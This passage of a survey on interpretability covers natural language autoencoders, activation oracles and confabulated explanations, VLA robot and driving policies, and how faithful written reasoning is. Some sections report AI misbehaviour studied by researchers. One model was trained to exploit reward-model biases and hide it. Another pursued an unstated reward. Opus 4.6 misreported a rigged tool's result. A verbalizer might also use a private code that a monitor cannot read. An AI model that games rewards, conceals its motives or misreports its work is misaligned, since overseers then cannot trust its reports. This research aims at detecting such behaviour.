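Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises snippets of text, emphasising whatever would help to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and without it the verbalizer writes nonsense. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write texts that lead to a good reconstruction. The reconstructor improves at the same time.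 The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the mean activation is (0, 0), and the average squared distance from the mean is 1. The target has just processed a sentence about a robot waiting at a kitchen door, and its activation is (1, 0).

| Verbalizer's text | Reconstruction | Squared error | FVE if this error is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A robot is waiting." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 | 0.60 |
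| "A robot is waiting at a kitchen door." | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.1² + 0.44² ≈ 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "A robot with a tray is waiting at a kitchen door." | (0.9, 0.44) | 0.1² + 0.44² ≈ 0.20 | 0.80 |

Mentioning the kitchen door helps the reconstructor, which raises the verbalizer's reward. The tray is made up, but the reconstructor ignores it, so including it doesn't lower the reward.

An NLA's text can include information that nobody thought to ask about, whereas an oracle needs a question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts described the user as a native Russian speaker, even at points before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The NLA's texts led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed this by finding examples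 in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

NLAs can also express ideas that a feature dictionary lacks. Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the training data.

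The method takes a lot of computation because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Editing a description to test it

If an NLA's text captures something that the target uses, a change to the text should lead to a predictable change in behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the text. They put the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ, and added it to the target's activation at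 the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

Adding a mouse-like vector might make a model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and added the resulting difference vector, odd answers became more common. A random vector had less effect. Since the edit changed only that word, it probably altered how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour depends on small details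 of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

These are interventions, so they are better evidence than a plausible description alone. But they test only the words the researchers edited, at one token. A successful edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" does not confirm the rest of the description, and the NLA's description for this couplet also referred to earlier lines that did not exist.

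### False claims that training does not remove

Invented details of this kind are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the NLA's claims against the text given to the target model and found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's explanation had the right subject but included a source that the passage did not mention. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. The researchers therefore advise users to read for themes and repeated claims rather than rely on single details.

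This advice is based on claims about the input, which anyone can check. Nobody has shown that it works as well for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the claims people need an NLA for.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source gave a performer's real name, and the NLA gave three different names, all wrong. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the term includes anything the text neither states nor implies, but these rates are still too high to trust any individual claim.

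The same descriptions were still informative. Given only the description, a language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs, confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The rate stayed flat in Anthropic's experiments, although the models and judges were different.

The invented tray illustrates why training may fail to remove false claims. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how often details affect the score in a released NLA by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became detectably worse for only about 2 per cent of them. This is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. But the score held up when the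 whole text was paraphrased and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the gist.

A good score might not require the words to have their usual meanings. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "garage" for "kitchen" and the reconstructor always read "garage" as "kitchen". A human reader would be misled, but the reconstruction would be just as good. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can detect such a consistent relabelling. In practice, private codes do not seem to be the main problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two released NLAs, but both had trouble with details.

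*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* presents the general problem as a confusion between identifying an activation and describing it. "The man in the red coat" may be enough to find the right guest at a party even if his coat is orange. Denamganaï tested this by asking automated judges to pick a true account of a conversation from several false ones. On his scale, 0 is no better than with mismatched evidence and 100 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, judges given either the activation or the text from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) scored 58 to 74 when the false accounts described other conversations. When the false accounts changed only one or two details of the same conversation, a language-model judge given the NLA's text scored 12 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 for Gemma-3-12B.

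An NLA can also leave out information an investigator needs. Denamganaï gave the two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out when the hint caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLAs' texts never mentioned the hint.

### The verbalizer may be describing the prompt or its own knowledge

Suppose a target model is given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a verbalizer that is given the target's activation outputs "Paris". The target may have recalled the city, or the verbalizer may have recovered the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activation and supplied "Paris" from its own weights. In the second case, the answer reveals no more about the target than a reader could have guessed from the prompt.

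Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, argue that earlier tests could not distinguish these possibilities. They examined two methods that predate the latest oracles. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about activations. The test questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency.

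The first experiment gave the verbalizing model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this text-only method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the text-only method did better than both.

Next, they trained a separate network to turn activations back into the prompt and had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. This method again scored about 0.64 on average across the six sets of questions. Recovering the prompt would therefore be enough to explain LIT's score, though this does not prove that LIT works that way.

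They then fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, to give it knowledge that the verbalizer lacked. Three versions of the biographies gave very different results.

- When a person's attributes fitted their name, LIT named the correct country 72 per cent of the time. The name alone could have suggested it.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's score for countries fell to 3 per cent.
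- When both the names and the attributes were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes.

Another possible explanation for the zeros is that the facts were hard to read from the activations by any method. In a related test with at most ten options for each attribute, a classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

The reverse experiment is more convincing. The researchers taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target's training included nothing about these people. LIT gave the "correct" attribute in 12 to 45 per cent of cases. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but even a guess from the list of invented attributes had to come from the verbalizer's own knowledge.

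### Better tests and training

The secret-word game addresses part of the objection. The word never appears in the target's text, so a verbalizer that only recovers the text will get it wrong. Torrielli and colleagues note that in their version, no method could be right more than one time in twenty without activations. The four oracles they tested named the word in 22 to 43 per cent of cases. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and recovered most of the secret words from the NLA's description of the difference. But the secrets are ordinary words such as "blue" and "ship", which any verbalizer has already learned, so success in this game doesn't show that a verbalizer could report a fact that only the target has learned.

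In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, the model did better when given a natural language autoencoder's description of its activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained clues that the model did not use when asked directly. A stronger model did much better from the text alone, so the result matters more for understanding Qwen3-8B than for identifying writers.

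In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data to make prompt recovery less useful. A language model splits some of the target's written reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but the activations there might contain the answer. For example, they might show that the target is about to abandon its approach. Bauer and colleagues also used activations from several layers and strengthened the signal that the oracle receives.

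The researchers built a benchmark, AObench, to measure the results. One test uses identical tokens that follow different texts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that only reads nearby words will fail it. The average AObench score, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions accounted for the largest single increase, to 0.310.

Bauer and colleagues are cautious about these gains. Their oracles still confabulate often. After training on narrow tasks, the oracles matched simple classifiers but never clearly beat them. In one early run, a model that received the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, although the researchers do not consider that run strong evidence.

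Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims in NLAs by adding a reward for claims that a language model could verify against the text. The descriptions became substantially more accurate when they used the reward only for a short final stage of training, but the verbalizer learned to be vague when they used it throughout. For an announcement that mentioned Cornell, the ordinary NLA named two other universities, while the one trained with the reward throughout wrote only "likely university setting".

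Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction score instead. The usual score depends on a single best guess at the activation. If a text narrows the possibilities to two opposite directions, the best guess is their average, which is zero, so the text gets no credit for ruling out the rest. Their Flow-NLA adds noise to the activation and rewards texts that help the reconstructor remove it, so ruling out possibilities improves the score. Across three models, 61 to 73 per cent of claims were still unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 to 84 per cent for NLAs trained in the usual way.

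Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains the target model so that a simple classifier can read chosen content from its activations. The classifier can then check what a verbalizer claims about that content. On a small model, the classifier scored a random true claim above a random false one 96 per cent of the time, up from 82 per cent without RECAP. Developers have to decide beforehand what to make readable, as they do with a robot's log.

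### When an oracle's confidence means something

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with low confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence in the secret-word game, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The table gives the range over four oracles. "Separation" is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

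| Source of the confidence | Correct answers (%) | Separation | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65 | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43 | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 22–43 | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" confidence | 22–43 | 0.64–0.81 | 7–43 |
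| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43 | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 |

Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful information. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another reported 100 per cent confidence in both the correct word, "blue", and a wrong answer, although repeated samples agreed on "blue" 75 per cent of the time and on the wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time. Scoring a list of candidate answers worked best, partly because it stops the oracle from answering with generic words such as "secret" or "password". With this method, at least 90 per cent of the answers in each oracle's most confident half were correct.

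Sampling can also filter out bad answers. In a similar game, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases passed the filter.

These figures apply to a game in which every question has one correct word. An investigator who wants to know why a model refused a request, or whether it has a hidden aim, usually has no list of candidates and no solved cases to calibrate against. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among samples in that situation, mainly to decide which answers to check by hand first. But if a verbalizer consistently fills a gap from its own knowledge, all twenty samples may give the same wrong answer.

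## Learned robot and driving policies: internals and written reasoning

A robot that runs entirely on a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate detector or planner to log the steps between the camera image and the movement. Any explanation of how the image led to the movement has to come from the network's activations or from the text that some VLAs generate before they move.

Most VLAs start as a vision-language model already trained on images and text. Some, such as OpenVLA, output each movement as seven special tokens. Others, such as π0.5, add a second network, the action expert, which takes the first network's activations as input and produces a series of movements at once.

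### A "slow" concept in a robot arm

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for concepts in single neurons. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum,

output = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ,

where *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that belongs to neuron *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how active that neuron is for the current input. Each *w*ᵢ makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, and these words suggest a label. One vector in the vision-language model behind an earlier VLA, π0, favours "mouse", "keyboard" and the French "clavier". Unlike a sparse autoencoder, this method needs no extra training data, which is scarce in robotics. Häon and colleagues found meaningful vectors about as often after robot training as before it, even though the trained VLA outputs only movements. Their standard was lenient, since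 only four of a vector's top 30 words had to share a pattern.

To test whether neurons associated with particular words affect movement, researchers chose 10 or 20 linked to "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a constant value. The simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA moved about 28 per cent further on average when they did this to the "fast" neurons than to the "slow" ones.

They then tried a version of π0 on a real UR5 arm, after training it on demonstrations at various speeds without speed labels. Altering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements of any condition, and had more effect than adding a descriptive word to the instruction. Altering the "fast" neurons or random ones made little difference. In a second task, altering the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, but altering the "high" ones had no noticeable effect. Each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test,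 the arm executed only the unaltered model's movements, and the researchers calculated what the altered versions would have done. The test therefore shows that altering the "slow" neurons shrinks the movements the model outputs, but not whether a slowed arm would still finish its task.

Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". An owner who asks why a robot is moving slowly therefore needs more than the label "slow", because the two cases would call for very different responses.

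### Naming features when the output is a movement

Researchers can label a language model's features by reading text, but *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that movements can't be read in the same way. A small change in one motor command might be noise, or it might make the robot miss a cup several seconds later. Finding out requires a complete run, which is slow and expensive.

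To find events such as a grasp or a release, software reduces the path of the robot's hand to a few straight segments, whose ends often coincide with these events. It groups similar events across runs, then scores each sparse autoencoder feature by how sharply its strength changes at those moments. The researchers then set high-scoring features to zero, one at a time, and run the robot again in simulation.

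| Location of the features | Success with no edit (%) | Without one event-linked feature (%) | Without one random feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language network (four layers) | 97 | 94–96 | 96 |
| π0.5, action expert (four layers) | 96 | 0–15 | 73–96 |

The event-linked features in OpenVLA clearly mattered more than random ones. In π0.5's action expert, removing a single event-linked feature almost always made the robot fail, but so did removing one that was merely very active, so the link to an event did not make a feature matter more. Removing features chosen for one task also harmed other tasks about equally. These features probably contribute to computations that many movements share, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their method would also miss an event that doesn't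 change the hand's path, such as a cup slipping in the gripper.

The same experiments exposed a problem with judging an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructs activations. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder captured 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations, but when the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the robot failed every task.

### Activations from another task

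Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a much larger intervention. They recorded a VLA's activations during task A, then inserted them while the model faced a different scene with instructions for task B. At each step they compared the resulting movement with the movements for both tasks, leaving out near-ties. By this measure, π0.5 reproduced task A's movement in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. The effect was far weaker in two other VLAs, SmolVLA (52.1 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0 per cent).

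Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm that could either stack blocks or put a soft toy in a bowl. The inserted activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 without them. When the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the activations encode movement to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task.

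This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. In π0.5, Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position used to compute a movement. That left the new scene almost no way to affect the output, and replaying the old motor commands would also have missed an object that had moved. Without the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the intact model was using its cameras to find it. In a benchmark they cite, small changes to object positions cut π0.5's success rate to at most 38 per cent, which is better evidence that VLAs depend on familiar positions.

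Changing the instruction is a simpler intervention, and its results are easier to interpret. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA, succeeded in 96 per cent of runs when the scene made the goal fairly obvious, but in only 12 per cent when a single scene allowed ten different goals. When the instruction told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet a simple classifier could identify the kind of instruction each VLA had received from its late layers, with over 99 per cent accuracy. An explanation based on that classifier could correctly state that the network represented the instruction but wrongly imply that the robot was following it.

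In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions and used activation patching to find the layers where the change affected the predicted movement. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on the prediction but changed the overall pattern of activations comparatively little. An investigator who looked only for large changes in the activations could have missed this effect. The mismatch was not clear in π0.5, and the study compared predictions with recorded demonstrations instead of letting a robot act on them.

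### Editing what a driving model writes

Some VLAs write one or more sentences of reasoning before they move, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk." Unlike a report written afterwards, this text can affect the movement, because the model takes it as input when it computes what to do next. But the model also takes camera images as input, so it might make the same movement even if the text were different.

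Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the link between written reasoning and driving actions in four models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its path in one sequence of tokens. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, write a single sentence of reasoning and use a separate network to generate the path. ORION also has a separate path generator, which receives a planning vector rather than the text. The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

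The researchers let each model write its reasoning and plan a path. They then edited the reasoning, kept everything else fixed and had the model plan again. There were five edits:

- *delete*, which removes the text;
- *filler*, which replaces it with dots and line breaks of the same length;
- *swap*, which inserts a decision from another scene;
- *mistake*, in which a language model rewrites the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
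- *negate*, which uses a template to contradict the decision, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a clear road.

A model might react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also paraphrased the original reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original),

where *D* is the average distance between corresponding points on two planned paths. They also needed a scale, because some models change their paths more readily than others. For this they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. Suppose a reversed decision moves the path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 and blank cameras move it by 3. The effect of the edit is 0.6 metres, or 20 per cent of the camera effect.

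| Effect as a percentage of the camera effect | AutoVLA, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | ORION, DriveLM | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 19.0 | 25.9 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Filler | 16.6 | 17.1 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Swap | 0.5 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Mistake | 8.3 | 10.1 | −0.7 | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| Negate | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 18.3 |
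| *Camera effect in metres* | *2.37* | *2.58* | *2.41* | *3.24* | *3.28* |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to losing their text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 hardly reacted to losing its text, but all three changes of meaning moved its path, with the largest effect reaching 19.46 per cent of the camera effect. Alpamayo-R1 reacted strongly only to *mistake*. The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning, which may be why it was more sensitive to meaning.

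Blank cameras are an extreme condition, so even an edit with a large effect on driving could look small by comparison. The 19.46 per cent therefore does not mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the decision. The edits covered Alpamayo's whole sentence, but only one block of AutoVLA's reasoning and only the justification that follows ORION's recommendation. If the original decision remained elsewhere in the text, that could partly explain why AutoVLA and ORION reacted so little.

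### Stated directions and removed objects

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasoning matched the accompanying path. They took scenes where the reasoning included a plan to move left or right and recorded which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Paths that ended on the stated side | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89 |
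| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46 |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This may be partly due to the measure, because a car that nudges right within a lane that bends left will still end up on the left. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths on DriveLM ended about seven metres apart, so many of them were probably real turns, which are much easier to score.

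In the two tests, AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. A likely explanation is that the images and driving instructions determine both the text and the path. If so, its statement "I will turn left" would predict the path well but explain its cause poorly. Alpamayo-1.5's path did respond to changes in meaning, but its text was a poor guide to the path's direction.

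The last experiment changed the scene instead of the text. The researchers used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and its visible effects, such as its shadow, from every camera view. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then had each model write new reasoning and plan a new path.

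In their new reasoning, the models never treated the missing object as present, which suggests that they were not just repeating stock phrases. However, the planned path did not always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before. The study gives examples of this mismatch but does not report how often it occurred.

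### Corrected reasoning

The distance between two paths shows that an edit had an effect, but not whether the car did what the new text said. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* by correcting mistaken reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would accelerate because the light was green, but that light was for traffic going straight, and the arrow for the car's left turn was yellow. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

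They then automated the corrections. While the VLA is writing, a separate model estimates how likely the finished reasoning is to be correct. If the estimate falls too low, the separate model steers the VLA towards words that raise it. This increased the share of correct reasoning in Alpamayo-1.5 from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent, as judged by Claude Opus 5. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell by 30.4 per cent.

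The same method had a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper was holding an object rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated runs hardly changed. This part of the model's text seems to have had little effect on the arm's actions.

DeepThinkVLA does not ignore all of its written reasoning. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave it ten tasks in a single scene, so the images did not show which task to do. They replaced the object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. To restore correct reasoning under a wrong instruction, they inserted the text the model had written when given the correct instruction.

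| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right object | Right object | 97.3 |
| Right object | Wrong object | 76.5 |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5 |
| Wrong object | Right object | 59.3 |

Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points even though the instruction was still wrong, so the reasoning text affected what the arm did. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that success would come within 15 points of normal performance, and it was still 38 points below normal. The wrong instruction probably affected the movement without going through the reasoning, although the conflict between the two texts may also have reduced success.

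In the other three sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, wrong object names in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. This may explain why the two studies of DeepThinkVLA differ. A camera can often show whether a gripper is holding something, so a sentence about it adds little, but the images could not show which of the ten tasks to do. The reasoning may therefore be faithful when it names the object to fetch ("I am fetching the cream cheese") but not when it says the object is already held ("I have already grasped it").

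### Functional and faithful reasoning

Developers usually add written reasoning because it improves performance. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that improves performance functional, and note that functional reasoning need not be faithful. They compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes. The planned paths often improved even when a human annotator judged the reasoning to be only as good as before, or worse.

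In their own driving model, the reasoning has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "keep lane". The path follows. In a fully faithful model, each part would depend only on the one before it, so replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would always produce a right turn, whatever the images showed. Testing this by intervention throughout training is impractical, so they check five pairs for consistency instead:

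consistency = *R*(images, description) × *R*(description, justification) × *R*(justification, decision) × *R*(decision, path) × *R*(justification, path).

Each *R* is 1 if the two items agree and 0 if they do not, so a single contradiction makes the product 0.

Consistency is necessary for faithfulness in this sense. If a car's model writes "slow down" and the car speeds up, its path did not follow from the stated decision. But consistency is not sufficient, because a model could compute its path directly from the images and also write an explanation that matches. AutoVLA's results fit this description, since its stated directions were usually right but its path barely changed when the text did.

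Foutter and colleagues trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, using labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. The team then trained the driving model with one reward for accurate paths and another for reasoning that Pinocchio judged consistent. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

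| Training | Average path error (m) | Fully consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Plus reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Plus reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Plus rewards for accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Pinocchio increased consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, but it also increased path error by about 4 per cent. Gemini also judged the final results, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning its particular standards.

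Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes, to test whether consistent reasoning helps in rare situations. The Pinocchio-trained model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path in only 7.6 per cent of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes.

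### Where justifications after the fact come from

Some of the problem may start in the training data. Developers often produce examples of reasoning by showing a language model a driving scene and the path the human driver then took, and asking it to explain the decision. A driving model trained on these examples learns to justify a known answer. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues compared explanations written with and without the path in view. Human raters found severe fabrications in 50 per cent of the explanations written with it and 29 per cent of those written without it. One explanation justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist.

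Huang and colleagues instead have the model commit to a decision from the scene alone before showing it several candidate paths to choose from. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this order raised the share of correct choices after reinforcement learning from 61.1 to 76.4 per cent. The grade for how well the reasoning followed from the scene barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.44, and reached 0.66 only when they also rewarded reasoning that met a checklist written for each scene. Like Pinocchio's consistency score, these grades are limited to assessing the text and don't measure its influence on the choice.

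### Stated facts that can veto a path

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) separates written reasoning from path planning, which avoids the question of whether a network uses its own reasoning. A vision-language model writes a fact sheet about the scene, including any red light, the vehicle ahead and the free distance. A separate planner, whose weights stay unchanged, proposes 32 paths and scores them. Ordinary code then removes every path that contradicts a stated fact, and the car takes the highest-scoring path that remains. For example, if the planner's highest-scoring path covers 30 metres but the fact sheet lists a red light with a stop line at 22 metres, the code rejects that path and records the red light as the reason.

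The researchers also gave the same facts to two trained components, one that re-ranked the planner's paths and one that generated new ones. Neither did detectably better with the facts than without them. The re-ranker changed its choice in more than a third of cases when the facts were removed, so it was using them, but nobody could tell which fact had led to which change. Both components scored below the original planner, and a better design might benefit more from the facts.

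With the rule-based check, the planner's driving score on a difficult benchmark rose from 41.2 to 43.6. Some of this gain could have come from simply changing the path, so the researchers compared the check with a control that switched to the next-best path in the same cases without consulting any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may not have helped at all. With exact facts taken from maps and annotations, the advantage over a similar control was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6, which suggests that correct facts help.

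The vision-language model often got facts wrong. It missed about a third of red lights in real images, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason for only 40 per cent of the check's 1,221 changes. An explanation that cites the stated fact would still be faithful when the fact was wrong, as with the coffee robot's "person ahead". An auditor can find these errors by comparing the fact sheet with the images. If the fact sheet omits a hazard, the check does nothing and leaves no such evidence. The check also does not record why the planner preferred the path the car finally took, because that preference comes from the planner's own network.

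## Transcripts and activations compared on the same behaviour

With language models, researchers can directly compare explanations based on a transcript with explanations based on activations. A transcript is a log of the prompts, tool calls and replies in a session. Researchers who run the model themselves can also save its activations. They can then change the prompt and run the model again to find out which explanation was right.

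### A tool that returned 492

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a fault that automated audits found before the model's release. When a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model sometimes told the user that the tool had returned the expected one. In one case, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the tool's different answer, despite an instruction in its system prompt to report results accurately.

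The transcript alone shows that the report was false, by the same kind of check that Smyth and colleagues used on file reviews, but it doesn't show why the model gave it. The model might have meant to deceive the user, or it might have worked out the answer itself and never relied on the tool.

Sparse autoencoder features associated with bugs and deception were active, which at first suggested deception. Anthropic's researchers then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each feature contributed to a particular output. The graph showed that two competing features contributed to the answer. One, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. The other, for "ends in 91", had already been active while the model read the question, before it called the tool, and it contributed more. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. Fraser-Taliente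 and colleagues found that descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) also referred to deception at that late point. They concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned it.

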